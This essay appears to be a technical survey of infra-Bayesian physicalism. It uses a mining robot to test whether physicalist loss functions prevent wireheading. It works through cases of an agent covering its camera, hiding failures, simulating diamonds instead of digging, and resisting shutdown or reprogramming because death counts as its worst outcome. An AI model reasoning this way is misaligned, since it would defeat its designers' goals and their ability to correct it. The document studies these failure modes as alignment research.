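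Asking whether the universe is running a program makes sense only if the agent can consider the program having a different output. A single distribution fixes the weight of each output, but a set of distributions does not have to.

The agent needs the same openness about its own behavior. If it assigned fixed probabilities to its own choices, considering an unlikely choice would mean deleting most of the weight in its belief. Missing weight counts as no loss, so unlikely choices would look excellent just because they were unlikely.

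### From beliefs to policies

Let B be the agent's belief set after it has transformed and averaged its hypotheses. The loss of a policy π, which gives the action π(h) after history h, is

L(π) = max Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α),

where the maximum is over the contributions θ in B that put all their weight on pairs (y, α) consistent with the agent following π. The agent prefers the policy with the smallest L(π).

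Suppose the program in the lamp example is the agent's own code, which runs once and outputs 0 or 1. Let the loss be 1 if the code is unrealized, 0.5 if it runs and outputs 0, and 0 if it runs and outputs 1. In the worst case, the code is unrealized with probability 0.4. The policy of outputting 0 then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the policy of outputting 1 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the agent outputs 1.

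With longer histories, it is less obvious which pairs are consistent with π. The simplest rule would require the agent's code to output π(h) for every possible history h. Kosoy and Appel object that this rule makes the agent account for copies of itself with false memories. An agent that has to allow for false memories cannot learn from experience. The agent also has to trust its computer's reports, because it could not learn if it doubted them.

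They therefore propose a "fair" rule, which requires the agent's code to output π(h) only for histories that meet two conditions:

- **The agent has lived through it.** At every earlier step in h, the universe really ran the agent's code on the history up to that point, and the output was the action that h records. Formally, every member of α gives that output.
- **The computer reported truly.** The results that h records from the computer agree with y.

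For example, suppose the mining robot's memory contains "I covered the camera", but the manifest facts include the fact that its code chose to dig. The robot never lived through the history in its memory, so the rule does not constrain what it does in that history. The rule also does not constrain it in a history where its computer reported that 91 is prime, if y correctly includes 91 = 7 × 13.

The conditions do not require the camera to be accurate. If the robot covers its lens and then sees a picture of a diamond, its code has still run on that history, so the history is as genuine as any other.

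Kosoy and Appel describe the fair rule as tentative. They prove that it depends only on what a policy does in histories the policy could lead to, as one would want. They also check that the theory reduces to the ordinary one when the world has a boundary and never simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. In such a world, an agent that cares only about its own history gives each policy the same loss as a Cartesian agent would.

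### Why more computation can never be worse

The bridge transform has a property that Kosoy and Appel call downward closure. If a contribution belongs to Br(Θ), it still belongs after some of its weight is moved from a set α to a smaller set α′ that also contains y. The support condition still holds. The swapping test deletes more weight when the set is smaller, so what remains is a smaller version of something Θ already contained. Θ contains all smaller versions of its members, so the altered contribution passes this test too.

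The agent judges each policy by the worst case, so it always has to consider that the universe might be running more than it seems to. Whatever loss function the designer writes, the agent behaves as if it had the function

L*(y, α) = max L(y, α′), where α′ ranges over the subsets of α that contain y.

A larger α has more subsets, so L* never decreases as α grows. A larger α also means that fewer computations are realized, so for a fixed y, running more computations never increases the loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

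In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires that having neither experience be at least as bad as having just one, which must be at least as bad as having both. The designer can choose any losses within those limits, but cannot make being in the red room worse than having neither experience.

A monotone loss therefore cannot penalize a delusion. Suppose the designer sets the loss to 1 if the universe runs the robot's code on a history with a faked image, and to 0 otherwise. The formula for L* always allows the set α′ = {y}, in which every computation is realized, including this one. So L* is 1 in every case, and the penalty gives the robot no reason to avoid anything.

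The designer could get around this by using y, which the principle holds fixed, and penalizing the robot whenever its code would output "cover the camera" in some situation, whether or not the universe runs that decision. But the designer would have to identify the deceptive actions in advance, as with Dewey's observation-utility maximizers.

The principle also implies, oddly, that destroying everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and that adding another world that has no contact with this one can never be bad, however much suffering it contains. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst outcome, so it has a reason to resist being shut down.

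People do not seem to have such preferences, since they can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel favor the explanation that humans are not perfect physicalists, but also consider that the formalism may be wrong or that one should simply accept the principle. They argue that an AI with a monotone version of a person's loss function would usually still do well by that person. It would go wrong when choosing between total destruction and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after something else had failed. They are more worried about an AI that serves several users and creates a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob, and the AI would not count them as bad.

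### The conservative bridge transform

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a simple way to avoid monotonicity by keeping only the members of Br(Θ) with the largest possible α. They rejected it because it would break compatibility with refinement, and they expected this to interfere with learning.

Ogren develops a version of the same idea, using mathematics that he credits to Kosoy. He calls the original transform liberal and the new one conservative. The conservative transform starts from the liberal one and proceeds in three steps:

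1. Keep only the maximal contributions, in which no weight can be added or moved to a larger α without leaving the liberal transform.
2. Apply every swap s to these, deleting weight as before when the new computational universe is outside α, and include the results.
3. Fill in the set by adding all mixtures, limits and smaller versions.

Informally, the agent now assumes that a program is not running unless its hypothesis implies that the program must be running. The second step prevents the agent from being sure of a program's output if nothing in the universe computes it. If the agent thinks that y might be true and that the physical world leaves y′ open, it must also allow that y′ might be true.

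Suppose the designer dislikes some program and sets a loss of 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the lamp has the same probabilities whichever output the program gives, the liberal transform allows the program to be running, so the worst-case loss is 1. Under the conservative transform, the program is not running and the loss is 0. If the lamp always matches the output, then under both transforms the program must be running and the loss is 1.

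| The lamp | Worst-case loss, liberal transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to do with the output | 1 | 0 |
| Always matches the output | 1 | 1 |

The conservative transform gives the agent a reason to prefer a world in which the program does not run. The designer can penalize running the robot's code on a faked image, or treat some experiences as worse than death. An agent that cares about its own experiences also no longer has to judge an outcome only by how its most fortunate copy fares.

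The hypotheses must still meet some conditions. For example, if one program runs only when another outputs 0, the universe must also run that other program, at least in part, because something physical depends on its output. Ogren proves that the conservative transform produces only hypotheses that meet these conditions, and that it can produce every such hypothesis. Applying the transform a second time changes nothing.

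### Whether this answers the worry about refinement

The conservative transform is not compatible with refinement, as Ogren acknowledges in a footnote. His counterexample has a single physical state and one program with two possible outputs, 1 and 2. An agent that allows every combination concludes that the program is not running, because nothing physical depends on its output. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. By narrowing its beliefs, it has arrived at a possibility it had ruled out.

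The other kind of refinement causes a similar failure. Under the conservative transform, a program counts as not running if the agent's description of the physical world leaves out a lamp that always matches the output, but counts as running once the description includes the lamp. The liberal transform avoids both reversals because it never rules out that a program is running.

So the objection of 2021 still applies to the transform, but it applies less to the hypotheses the transform produces. Ogren shows that any mixture of valid hypotheses is valid, and so is whatever several of them have in common. The second property matters when an agent combines different pieces of information, and Kosoy notes that the 2021 theory lacked it. An agent that is unsure whether a program is running can also use a hypothesis that allows for both possibilities. But it cannot rely on the conservative transform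 to preserve complete ignorance. Ogren says that in the example with a single physical state, the transform turns an absence of information into confidence that computations and physics are unconnected.

Kosoy thinks that part of the monotonicity principle still holds for what an agent can learn. An agent can find evidence that a program is running, but it can't be confident that a program is not running, because it may always have missed some traces. A robot with a penalty for running on faked images could therefore have a reason to avoid them without ever being sure it had succeeded.

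### What nobody has proved about learning

The theory so far specifies what a physicalist agent should prefer, given its hypotheses, but does not show that the agent would learn which hypothesis is true. The usual way to show that an agent learns is to prove a regret bound, a limit on how much the agent loses by starting out ignorant.

Such bounds exist for infra-Bayesian agents that are Cartesian. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel et al., 2025) extends a very general theory of regret bounds to agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. Kosoy, announcing the paper in *New Paper*, describes the results as analogous to those of the original theory but not quite as tight. One family of hypotheses predicts the result of only one recommended action in each state and leaves the results of other actions completely open, so an agent can benefit from a good rule of thumb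 without a full model of its world.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies agents that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, and measures their regret against the worst case of the true hypothesis. For the robot with two seams, the benchmark would be the 0.5 diamonds per turn that the first seam guarantees. The robot would incur no regret for missing the 0.8 that the second seam might have yielded.

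Neither result covers physicalist agents. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole in the subject. Proving a bound first requires a definition of regret under which a physicalist agent can learn at all. Kosoy and Appel had hoped that regret bounds would also confirm their fair rule, but that confirmation is still missing. Their other open problems include finding a natural way to favor simple physicalist hypotheses and handling goals defined by a theory of physics that involves chance.

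Kosoy has since proposed a definition of successful learning. An agent experimenting in the physical world may make an irreversible mistake, so no guarantee can cover every case. But an agent with enough computing power can experiment safely with programs, as long as the side effects of running them don't matter. Kosoy's agent therefore has a training phase, in which a learner chooses programs for a simulator to run. In the deployment phase that follows, a controller acts in the world using a program the learner wrote. The definition requires the agent's average excess loss to shrink toward zero as training gets longer.

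This is a standard for agents, and Kosoy does not prove that any agent meets it. The standard also ignores the effects of the simulations themselves, including what they add directly to the loss. That omission is significant because the agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs, and the simulations are among them.

Any guarantee will probably also need assumptions about the agent's own hardware. Ogren says formal guarantees require, for example, an uncorrupted memory. A theorem with that assumption would not apply to the cleaning robot that could overwrite its own beliefs.

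## The delusion box applied to physicalist agents

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs. In their 2021 article, Kosoy and Appel recommend this new kind of loss for two reasons: it lets an agent care about things it never observes, and it still makes sense when the agent changes how it describes physics. They do not mention wireheading. One might expect such an agent to have no use for a delusion box, because hanging a picture over a camera changes no mathematical fact, but Kosoy and Appel do not make this claim.

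Kosoy comes closer to the claim in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a wider research program. It describes a proposal for an AI that sees everything a person sees and optimizes that person's utility function. Kosoy objects that this would be an "experience machine", philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a device that gives people any experience they want without the events actually happening. Kosoy hopes that a better account of what utility functions can refer to would solve the problem, and lists physicalism as one possible account.

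That is only a hope, and it concerns a different design. What a physicalist mining robot would do depends on which physicalist loss it has. The robot's losses below come from applying Kosoy and Appel's definitions to it, but Kosoy and Appel do not state them.

### A selfish loss

A selfish loss depends only on which histories the universe runs the agent's program on. In Filan's interview *14 – Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants the universe to run its source code on an input in which it is taking a nice bath and eating tasty food. This suggests a possible problem, because the input could be the same without the bath or the food.

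To construct a selfish loss, Kosoy and Appel start from an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d), where d is a complete history that lasts until the agent's time runs out. Their Definition 3.1 turns it into

L_phys(y, α) = min max L(d).

The minimum is over the histories that the agent has experienced, and the maximum is over all the complete histories d that could continue each of them. An agent has experienced a history if it meets the two conditions of the fair rule: the agent really lived through it, up to and including its last action, and the computer reported nothing false. For each such history, the formula assumes the worst continuation anyone could write down, including continuations that the agent considers impossible. The loss is then the one that belongs to the best history. (If the universe never runs the agent's code, there is nothing to take a minimum over, and the natural convention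 is to assign the greatest possible loss.)

Let the mining robot's loss be 0 if its camera shows a diamond and 1 otherwise. After the robot receives the image, it makes one last choice, such as which way to drive home. This choice doesn't affect the loss, but it leaves a physical trace that the robot's code ran on the image.

| What the universe runs the robot's code on | Loss |
|---|---|
| The starting situation, then an image of a diamond | 0 |
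| The starting situation, then an image of an empty tray | 1 |
| The starting situation only, because a rockfall destroys the robot before it sees anything | 1 |
| The starting situation, then both images, in two copies of the robot | 0 |

Nothing in the formula depends on where the image came from. Kosoy and Appel's Corollary 4.3 makes this precise. It says that a physicalist agent with the loss L_phys gives every policy exactly the loss that a Cartesian agent with the loss L would give it, under these conditions:

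- The environment responds only to what the agent actually does, and not to what it would have done in some other situation.
- The physical state is a full record of the agent's actions and observations, and the agent's hypothesis leaves its own policy completely open.
- The agent's computer reports nothing false and never simulates the agent in situations that do not occur.

In this result, the only programs are the agent's own code on its various inputs. A second corollary allows a general-purpose computer, as long as the other programs are not entangled with the agent's code.

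A single record, such as "covered the camera, saw a diamond, turned left", encodes what the robot's code chose at the start and what it chose after seeing the image, but nothing about what it would have chosen in any other situation. The robot's experienced histories are therefore the successive stages of this record. The last stage is the complete record, which has no continuation that could be worse, so the loss is L(d).

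A delusion box can meet all these conditions. It responds to the agent's real actions, and showing the camera a false image doesn't make the computer's report false. Covering the camera therefore has a loss of 0, while digging has an expected loss of 0.4, so the selfish robot covers its camera. Like the reward maximizer, it digs instead only if it gives the picture less than a 0.6 chance of fooling the camera.

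Defining the loss on computations does not remove the incentive to wirehead, because the robot's code running on a pleasant image is itself a computation, and hanging up the picture is the surest way to make the universe run it.

### False images and false calculations

A selfish physicalist agent does have one kind of observation that it cannot profit from faking, which is a report from its own computer.

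Suppose the robot can run a program P that outputs 0 or 1, and the robot's loss is 0 if the computer reports a 1; otherwise, the loss is 1. The robot could tamper with the computer so that it always reports a 1. If P really outputs 0, that report is false, so a history that contains it does not count as experienced. The longest history that does count ends with the decision to tamper, and its worst continuation has a loss of 1.

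| | Loss if P outputs 1 | Loss if P outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist robot runs P properly | 0 | 1 |
| Physicalist robot tampers | 0 | 1 |
| Cartesian robot runs P properly | 0 | 1 |
| Cartesian robot tampers | 0 | 0 |

Tampering benefits the Cartesian robot but not the physicalist robot. This is consistent with the corollary, which assumes that the computer never reports anything false.

The camera has no such protection because the loss depends on y, the true outputs of all the programs. Since y has no entry for the contents of a tray, an image of a diamond cannot conflict with it the way a report that P outputs 1 can.

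The protection is also limited because it depends on knowing which observations are reports from the computer, and Kosoy and Appel leave open how to tell. If the robot had to read the result from a screen through its camera, the result would be just another image, and a picture of a 1 would work as well as a real result. Kosoy and Appel's purpose was to let the agent learn from its computer, and protection against tampering is a side effect.

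Another side effect is that none of the agent's experiences after a false report count either, because every longer history still contains the report. One faulty calculation is therefore as bad for a selfish agent as death, so the agent has a strong reason to keep its computer accurate.

### Survival and extra copies

Death is the worst thing that can happen to a selfish physicalist agent because the formula takes a maximum over the agent's possible continuations. When the universe runs the agent for one more step, that step rules out some continuations and adds none, so the worst remaining continuation cannot get worse.

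Suppose the mining robot operates for ten steps and its loss is the fraction of steps at which the camera does not show a diamond. It covers the camera at once and sees a diamond at every step. If it survives to the end, its loss is 0. If someone shuts it down after four steps, the worst continuation has six bad images, and its loss is 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent both shutdown and reprogramming, the latter because the universe would then be running a different program.

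Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer also protects its program, but only to keep receiving false rewards. The physicalist agent's preference for protecting its program follows from the loss itself, in any environment, with or without a delusion box. Definition 3.1 is one way to construct a selfish loss, and Kosoy and Appel call it somewhat arbitrary, but the monotonicity principle makes death the worst outcome under every selfish loss.

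The physicalist agent is less strict about what counts as survival than the survival agent of 2011, which avoids losing its program for even a single step. Kosoy told Filan that sleep does not interrupt a physicalist agent's existence if its actions and observations later continue from the same point. The mining robot would accept a night without power if it expected someone to restart it with its memory intact, or the destruction of its body if another machine continued its history. It also has no reason to survive once nothing that happens later can change its loss, whereas the survival agent always tries to survive.

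Extra copies cannot hurt a selfish agent, because they can only add histories to the set over which the minimum is taken. Identical copies make no difference. Kosoy argues that there is no clear way to count them. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is hard to say how many copies there are in a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays.

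Copies with different experiences do affect the loss. If the robot could send copies of itself to several independent seams, its loss would be 0 as long as any copy saw a diamond, so its expected loss would be 0.4² = 0.16 with two copies and 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, with five. This gives the robot a second way to approach a perfect score, although this one involves actual digging.

### A loss on states the agent does not observe

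Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.2 covers agents that care about something they cannot see. The designer describes the world with a set of states and supplies two rules. The observation rule E gives the observation each state produces. The transition rule T is a program that computes the next state from the current state, the agent's action and an action by "nature", which stands for everything else that affects the result.

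The loss has the same form as before, but the minimum is now over "admissible" histories, which include the hidden states. A history is admissible if it meets three conditions:

- The agent has experienced the visible part of it.
- Each observation is the one that E gives for the state at that moment.
- Each state after the first is the one that T gives, and this output of T is among the manifest facts.

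Suppose the mining robot's states record whether there is a diamond in the tray and whether a picture covers the lens. The rule E gives an image of a diamond if the lens is covered, and otherwise an image of the tray. Nature's action is the spot that the drill happens to hit. There are five equally likely spots, three of them contain diamonds, and the robot knows which. Before it acts, the robot sees an empty tray, which settles the starting state. (The definition restricts the first state only through its observation, so without this look the formula could assume that the tray had been full all along.)

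If the robot only covers its camera, T gives a state with an empty tray and a covered lens. This is the only state consistent with both T and what the camera shows, so the loss is 1. Digging has an expected loss of 0.4, so the robot digs. Everitt and Hutter (2016) also included the condition of the sensors in the state.

The result is less reassuring if the robot can dig and cover the camera in the same turn, as Ring and Orseau's delusion box allows. Suppose the drill hits an empty spot. The picture hides this, so the camera image is also consistent with the drill having hit one of the three good spots. A history with a diamond is then admissible if T's output for a good spot is among the manifest facts. It is, because the robot is certain of that output, and the bridge transform counts a program as running if the agent is certain of its output. The formula selects this history because it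 is the best one, so the loss is 0.

The robot avoids this result if it knows that three of the five spots contain diamonds but cannot work out which. When the drill hits an empty spot, the physical world encodes T's output for that spot but does not determine the output for any other individual spot, so no history with a diamond is admissible and the loss is 1.

| Action | Expected loss if the robot knows which spots contain diamonds | Expected loss if it knows only that three of them do |
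|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 1 |
| Dig and cover the camera | 0 | 0.4 |

A loss on hidden states removes the reward for covering the camera instead of digging, but it can create a reward for hiding failures. Oddly, it is the better-informed robot that benefits from blinding itself. This happens because taking the minimum counts anything the robot cannot see in its favor. This looks like a flaw in the particular construction, and another physicalist loss could perhaps avoid it.

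The designer could also fix the problem directly by setting the loss to 1 whenever the lens ends up covered, since the state records the condition of the lens. But the designer would have to think of covered lenses beforehand, as with the other remedies that list forbidden acts. The definition also permits a loss that depends only on the images, and a robot with that loss would go back to covering its camera.

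### When the designer forgets the lens

The designer may not have thought of covered lenses. Suppose the states record only the tray, and E gives an image of a diamond exactly when the tray contains one.

If the robot covers its camera without digging, the camera shows a diamond, so E requires a full tray. But covering a camera does not produce diamonds, so T still gives an empty tray. No state satisfies both rules. The last admissible history therefore ends before the image arrives, and its worst continuation has a loss of 1. Because the robot treats being deluded like dying, it does not cover the camera.

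This result depends on T. If T also allowed a diamond to roll into the tray by itself when nature takes a certain action, and the robot knew this, the picture would fit a history in which that happened. Covering the camera would then have a loss of 0, so the robot would cover it. Including the lens in the observation rule would not prevent this, because a covered lens hides the tray whether it is full or empty. But it would let the designer penalize a covered lens, which is impossible if the states leave the lens out.

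An incomplete observation rule can also lead an otherwise honest robot to fake its camera image. Suppose the camera fails one time in ten and shows a black image, which E does not give for any state. The robot's admissible history then ends, and its loss is 1 even if there is a diamond in the tray. Digging alone now has an expected loss of 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. If the robot also hangs up the picture, it always sees an image that E allows, and its expected loss is at most 0.4. It would therefore hang up the picture to hide the camera's failures.

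### How this compares with model-based utility

Hibbard's agents compute utility from a learned model. In the simplest case they behave as physicalist agents do, and a robot that cares about the tray does not replace digging with a picture. Both approaches need some description of what the designer wants and of how the sensors relate to it, but they divide the work of providing that description differently.

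Hibbard's designer has to specify the tray so that the agent can match it to a variable in its learned model. Under Definition 3.2, the designer writes E and T as part of the loss, which is more work and leaves more room for mistakes like the forgotten lens. But the agent needs no matching step, because the bridge transform determines which of T's outputs are manifest regardless of how the agent describes the mine. A real mine might not count as running a simplified program like T, so the matching problem may remain in another form.

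The two approaches also treat uncertainty differently. Hibbard's agent weights each possible state by its probability, so digging and covering the camera gives a utility of 0.6, equivalent to a loss of 0.4, regardless of what the robot knows about the spots. Model-based utility is safer on this point.

Kosoy has other objections to such averages. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) points out that replacing an unobserved reward with its expected value leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged but changes the agent's regret. Suppose the mining robot has to send each diamond down one of two chutes, only one of which leads to the owner, and nothing the robot can observe depends on which. It gives each chute a probability of one half, so it expects 0.5 per diamond from either. Its regret, measured against an agent that knows the right chute, can be as high as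 1 per diamond forever and averages 0.5. Once expected values replace the real rewards, the comparison agent also values both chutes at 0.5, so the regret falls to zero even though the robot has learned nothing.

Kosoy's 2019 solution was for Cartesian agents, so a goal about unobserved things does not require physicalism. It defines reward on "instrumental states", which count as different only if some sequence of actions would reveal a difference. Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind that respects probabilities, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. In the essay's example, an agent makes paperclips inside a box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter shows the agent how it is doing but ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time.

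Whether this approach resists a delusion box depends on which experiment defines the reward. With the picture over the lens, the robot gets the reward if it is based on what the camera would show now, but not if it is based on what the camera would show after someone wiped the lens clean. If the picture could never come off and nothing else revealed what was in the tray, a full tray and an empty one would be the same instrumental state, so the robot could not prefer either. Definition 3.2 has no such restriction, but it does not guarantee that the agent can learn what it needs to know.

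The clearest advantage of the physicalist approach is that all agents' losses have the same domain. A robot with a camera and an operator with eyes have different observations, so a loss defined on the robot's observations cannot also be the operator's loss. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives this as one reason not to define every goal in terms of observations, because doing so makes it impossible to say that two agents want the same thing. But both agents can share a loss that depends on which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this would make it easier to transfer a person's loss function to an AI. Kosoy also told Filan that the shared domain could help get an AI to report honestly what it knows, because it gives the AI and the person a common subject.

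Definition 3.2 lets agents share a domain but does not give them a shared goal. Its first condition refers to the agent's own experience, so two robots with the same E, T and L would still have different losses. This condition also prevents the agent from valuing anything that happens after its death. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a bodyguard robot that should step in front of a bullet if nothing else would save its client. Under Definition 3.2, the robot's admissible history ends when the bullet hits, and the worst continuation is presumably one in which the client dies anyway. Kosoy and Appel mention a version in which T leaves the agent out, and they define other losses that do not refer to the agent's experience. These look better suited to the bodyguard.

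### What an agent expects a towel to do

The physicalist robot discussed so far knows what its picture does. Kosoy and Appel's example of a towel thrown over a camera is about this knowledge, and in this respect the physicalist agent has an advantage over a Cartesian one.

For a Cartesian agent, the hypothesis that physics changes once every pixel is black is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. If the exception takes 20 bits, AIXI gives it about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. Ordinary experience never lowers this proportion, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until the camera goes black. A blackout would refute this exception, but not one that begins after a thousand black images in a row.

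Kosoy and Appel estimate that in a physicalist hypothesis, the same exception takes about as many bits as the agent's source code. If that code is a million bits long, the exception gets a proportion of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰.

A Cartesian robot whose loss depends on what is actually in the tray would cover its camera instead of digging only if it assigned a probability above 0.6 to the hypothesis that covering the camera fills the tray. A hypothesis with a millionth of the weight would not change its choice. Such hypotheses matter more when the honest options are almost equally good, or when a strange hypothesis predicts an enormous payoff. A physicalist robot is less likely to make this mistake, but its accurate beliefs do not help if its loss is selfish. If its loss depends only on the image, it hangs up the picture even though it knows that this will not produce a diamond.

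## When a simulation satisfies the goal

A physicalist loss does not have to depend on the agent's own experience. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.3 describes an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life, and they extend the idea to one that wants diamonds. This agent places no value on camera images, so it gains nothing by putting a picture of a diamond in front of its camera. However, it may do better by simulating a diamond than by digging for one.

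### A loss for a cellular automaton

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state at the same time, each according to the states of nearby cells. In the Game of Life, each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid.

The designer supplies programs that compute a cell's state any number of steps ahead from the cells around it, and a loss L(g) for every complete history g of the grid. The agent's loss is

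L_phys(α) = min max L(g).

The minimum is over admissible pairs (C, h), where C is a finite region of space and time and h gives the state of every cell in it. The maximum is over all complete histories g that agree with h inside C. A pair is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- **The region includes its own past.** If C contains a cell at some step, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it.
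- **The universe runs the dynamics.** Each later state in C is the one that the designer's programs compute from the earlier states, and these outputs are among the manifest facts.

For example, influence spreads by one cell per step in the Game of Life. If C contains a glider in a 3 × 3 block at step four, it must also contain the surrounding 11 × 11 block at the start. The computation can happen anywhere in the universe.

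The conditions restrict only later states, so a region that contains only starting states is always admissible. A loss that rewarded gliders at the start would therefore be at its minimum before the universe ran, so the designer has to score later steps.

The definition also does not count repetitions. The programs have no input for a cell's location, so once the universe has computed one glider, the same outputs support a history with a million gliders placed far apart. This fits Kosoy's view that identical copies count only once, but it is odd for an agent meant to maximize the number of gliders.

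### The diamond maximizer

Kosoy and Appel's diamond maximizer works the same way, with a theory of physics in place of the cellular automaton. The designer picks a theory in which diamonds can be defined. A history containing a diamond then counts if the universe runs the computation that simulates that history.

For the mining robot, let the loss be 0 if some admissible history contains a collection tray with a diamond in it after the start, and 1 otherwise. The loss has to include the tray, because otherwise a diamond anywhere in the universe could satisfy it. Suppose that no other such tray has ever held a diamond.

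The robot now has a third action, which is to simulate a small patch of physics on its own computer. It chooses a starting state with a diamond already in the tray and runs the simulation forward. It knows that the diamond will survive, but it can't say exactly where each vibrating atom will be until it has done the calculation. (If it already knew the exact result, the bridge transform would count the program as running, and the loss would be 0 whatever the robot did.)

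| Action | Expected diamonds in the real tray | Expected loss if the mine runs the designer's physics | Expected loss if the mine only resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulate a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot simulates a diamond, and would do so even with an added penalty of anything less than 0.4. This happens because, under the best-case rule, the loss depends only on the best history the universe runs, and the robot can choose the starting state of its simulation but not of the mine.

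The last column shows a worse problem. Suppose the designer's program uses classical physics. Real atoms obey quantum mechanics, so their positions may not encode the program's exact outputs, in which case a real diamond would not count. A simulated diamond would still count, because the computer runs the program exactly.

The designer could not make simulation require too much computation just by asking for a one-carat stone, which contains about 10²² atoms. A perfect crystal repeats the same arrangement throughout, and repetition doesn't matter under the definition, so the robot would only have to compute each distinct arrangement once. A large stone with irregular flaws would be harder to simulate.

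### Running a copy of the agent

A selfish robot can use its computer in a similar way. Suppose it chooses to simulate and then runs its own code on the history "chose to simulate, saw a diamond". The original robot did make that choice, so the copy's memory is genuine under the fair rule. The universe has run the robot's code on an image of a diamond, so the selfish loss is 0. A copy that remembered digging would not count, because the robot's code never chose to dig.

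The selfish loss depends only on the best-off copy, so it makes no difference even if the original is still looking at an empty tray. This method also does not require fooling a camera, so a robot that doubts its picture will work has a reason to prefer it.

A robot with a ten-step life could run the copy through all ten steps in a fraction of a second. Once the copy finished with a loss of 0, the original would have no reason to resist shutdown, since nothing that happened to the original could change the loss.

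### Why Kosoy finds the equivalence liberating

In 2022, Filan asked Kosoy whether a physicalist agent could want chairs if the universe turned out to be classical and sofas if it turned out to be quantum. Kosoy answered that in some sense it could not. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it, so the agent values both equally.

Filan then compared a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical universe with a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss would not really differ between the two.

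Kosoy said that one could object to this, or find it liberating because it removes the puzzle of what separates a simulated thing from a real one. Kosoy doubted that we should care any less about trees or happy people if physicists discovered that our universe was a simulation.

This is a good reason not to make a goal depend on what the universe is ultimately made of. It is a weaker reason to treat the robot's simulation and the mine as equal. The mine's owner can tell them apart without settling any metaphysics, because only the mine yields a stone the owner can cut or sell.

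### Whether this is wireheading

The robot that simulates a diamond is not wireheading by Hibbard's delusion-box test, because it has falsified no observations. Its camera shows an empty tray, it believes the tray is empty, and it has achieved its own goal. On this view, a designer who wanted a physical diamond misspecified the goal.

Under a broader definition, the simulation does count as wireheading. The LessWrong wiki page *Wireheading* extends the term to any method of producing "counterfeit utility" that feels good but fails to deliver what we value. A diamond-maximizing robot may not feel anything, but the rest of the definition fits. The designer included a physics program to describe diamonds in the mine, and the robot satisfied that description on its computer instead, which is equivalent to a reward maximizer interfering with its sensor.

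The boundary may be vague. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong considers an AI that controls the weather and must raise air pressure, as measured by the world's barometers. Building a small airtight dome around each barometer looks like wireheading, while building one dome around the whole Earth looks like a reasonable way to do the job. For domes of intermediate size, the answer is unclear. Simulations also vary in size, from a few atoms in a tray to an entire planet.

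Whichever word one prefers, the mining robot gains nothing by falsifying its inputs, but it can satisfy its goal with a substitute that scores better than digging and produces no diamond.

### When the goal is about people

The case for calling the simulation a success is much stronger if the goal concerns people. Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent could care about programs that represent other people, or about a whole society as one large computation. If a person is a computation, then a simulated person who lives well is a real person living well.

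This depends on a disputed view of the mind. *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (Taylor, 2025) supports that view with an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a person's brain is replaced bit by bit with a simulation that behaves identically. If the finished simulation had no experiences, the person's experiences must have faded gradually or vanished suddenly along the way, with no change in behavior. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious would reject the argument and see a simulated society as no better than a simulated diamond.

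The best-case rule can leave real people unprotected even if simulated people are conscious. Suppose an AI's loss is low when the universe runs a flourishing town. Once the AI simulates such a town, its loss is low, and it has no further reason to help the people in the real town.

Kosoy and Appel's argument that such an AI would usually still serve its user well partly assumes that the AI has no incentive to create extra worlds. But being able to simulate worlds with few resources seems to give it one. Kosoy has noted that a loss could instead add up contributions from different programs. The real town would then still count, but so would every new simulated town, and the AI might prefer to spend its resources on the simulated ones.

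### What counts as running a program

In the theory, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. A record of the output is enough. If someone simulated the same patch of physics years ago and printed the result, the mining robot's loss is 0 before it does anything, because the printout encodes the output. A drawing of a diamond does not count, because it would look the same whatever the program's output was.

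Records are more troubling when the program is a person. A complete transcript of someone's words might determine the output of a program that computes what that person says. The theory would then count the program as realized, though few people would accept that a transcript is alive. The designer could also require the person's inner states by treating each step of the program as a separate program whose output must be manifest. A transcript would usually not determine most of those outputs.

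Encrypted simulations are a harder test. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* highlights a question from a talk by the physicist and computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked whether a simulated mind would be conscious if it ran under this encryption and the decryption key was lost.

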